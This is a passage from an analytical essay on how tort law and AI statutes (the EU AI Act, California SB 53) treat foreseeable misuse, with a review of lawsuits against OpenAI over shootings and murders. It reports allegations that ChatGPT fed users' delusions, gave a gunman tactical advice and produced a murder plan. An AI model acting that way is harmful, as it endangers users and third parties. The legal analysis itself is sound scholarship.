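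Negligence also requires a duty of care. American courts generally do not require a person to warn strangers about someone else's plans, even if he foresees a crime, but they make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists must use reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A developer that stayed silent about a dangerous customer might argue that it was like a bystander, but the customer's victims would reply that it was supplying him with a service at the time.

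Someone injured by a product can instead allege that its design was defective. The American Law Institute defines a design as defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The published experiments with filtered training data could therefore help a plaintiff show that an alternative existed, but she may first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, avoids that argument by expressly including software.

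### Foreseeable risk in the AI statutes

Legislators also rely on foresight in rules for AI. The EU's AI Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must consider such misuse when they manage risks. A provider cannot avoid this duty by stating a narrow purpose, because the definition covers foreseeable uses outside the stated purpose.

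The definition suits a tool with a particular job, such as sorting job applications, better than a general model that people can use for almost anything. For the most capable general models, the Act uses another idea, *systemic risk*. A systemic risk is specific to these models' most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. It also has a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on things like public health and security. Developers must test these models and assess and mitigate the risks, whether they trained for a dangerous skill or it was a by-product.

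California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, an exclusion that roughly corresponds to the concept of uplift.

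The invented laboratory's 5 per cent chance of a mass poisoning would probably fall within this definition. Sixty separate poisonings with one victim each would fall outside it because no single incident would be large enough. The victims' families would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which several real families are now testing in court.

### The suits against OpenAI

In September 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI was facing more than 50 suits over harm to users and other people. The largest group concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at the secondary school.

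OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but it did not tell the police. The attacker later used a second account. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits in a federal court in California. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports British Columbia's allegation that the company's leaders rejected such an internal recommendation. Survivors say in a complaint quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone.

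OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which is an imminent and credible risk. In November it asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that it is not a psychotherapist with a duty to protect third parties, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a "product". It adds that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

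On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the ChatGPT records become public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the parties to hide only a person's name and passages with practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. Her order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI has asked her to send the cases to British Columbia, and she scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

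If someone accused OpenAI of aiding the attack, the fact that it closed the account would be good evidence that it did not want the attack to succeed. In a negligence claim, the same fact may show that staff had noticed a danger, and the court would have to ask whether closing the account was enough. If the allegation is true, the employees also knew something much more specific than anything Cox knew about its subscribers.

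British Columbia's privacy commissioner is conducting a separate investigation. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Other suits concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two men. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman tactical advice, and that his conversations would have led "any thinking human" to realise he was planning to hurt people. EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot gave publicly available factual information and did not promote harmful activity. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company over ChatGPT's links to this shooting and other crimes.

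OpenAI's defences in Florida correspond to several of the moral arguments. It argues from foresight when it says it could not have known what the shooter planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*), a defence that emphasises the shooter's own choice. In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

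Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was trying to kill him. The argument that a user's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation is weak here, because the family says the chatbot corrupted that choice. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the estate's suit merely because the mother's estate was also suing in a state court. His ruling, described in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, lets both cases continue and does not decide whether the allegations are true or whether ChatGPT was defective.

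A November suit makes a similar claim about a North Carolina woman. It alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

### Taking part and taking care

These plaintiffs mostly accuse OpenAI of ignoring a danger, not of wanting anyone shot. They have good legal reason to argue this way. The law often treats people as parties to someone else's wrong only if they intended it, but it requires them to take care against harm they can foresee.

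Judges and legislators seem to agree that joining in a wrong is different from knowingly making it easier, even when the victim suffers the same injury. A defender of double effect might cite this as support, but judges and legislators have practical reasons for the distinction that do not depend on double effect. If knowledge alone made a supplier a party to its customers' wrongs, Cox might have to disconnect a whole household because of one teenager. A duty of care can require something more moderate, such as a filter or an identity check, and a supplier that provides it can stay in business.

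The law does not always distinguish between intended and foreseen effects. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England commits an offence if he does something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that his act will assist it. He need not want the crime to happen, though he has a defence if he acted reasonably. Duff's gunsmith would be at serious risk of conviction. But a person who foresees a death may have no legal duty to prevent it, because there is generally no duty to warn strangers.

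Attitudes can also matter after a court has found a company careless. In California, a jury may add punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice, which the state's Civil Code defines to include both an intention to injure and despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Managers who never wanted a poisoning, but knew of the danger and did not care, could therefore face punitive damages, as could those who hoped for one. The rule resembles Thomson and Scanlon's view, because the company's attitude affects how severely the jury condemns it, not whether it should have installed the filter.
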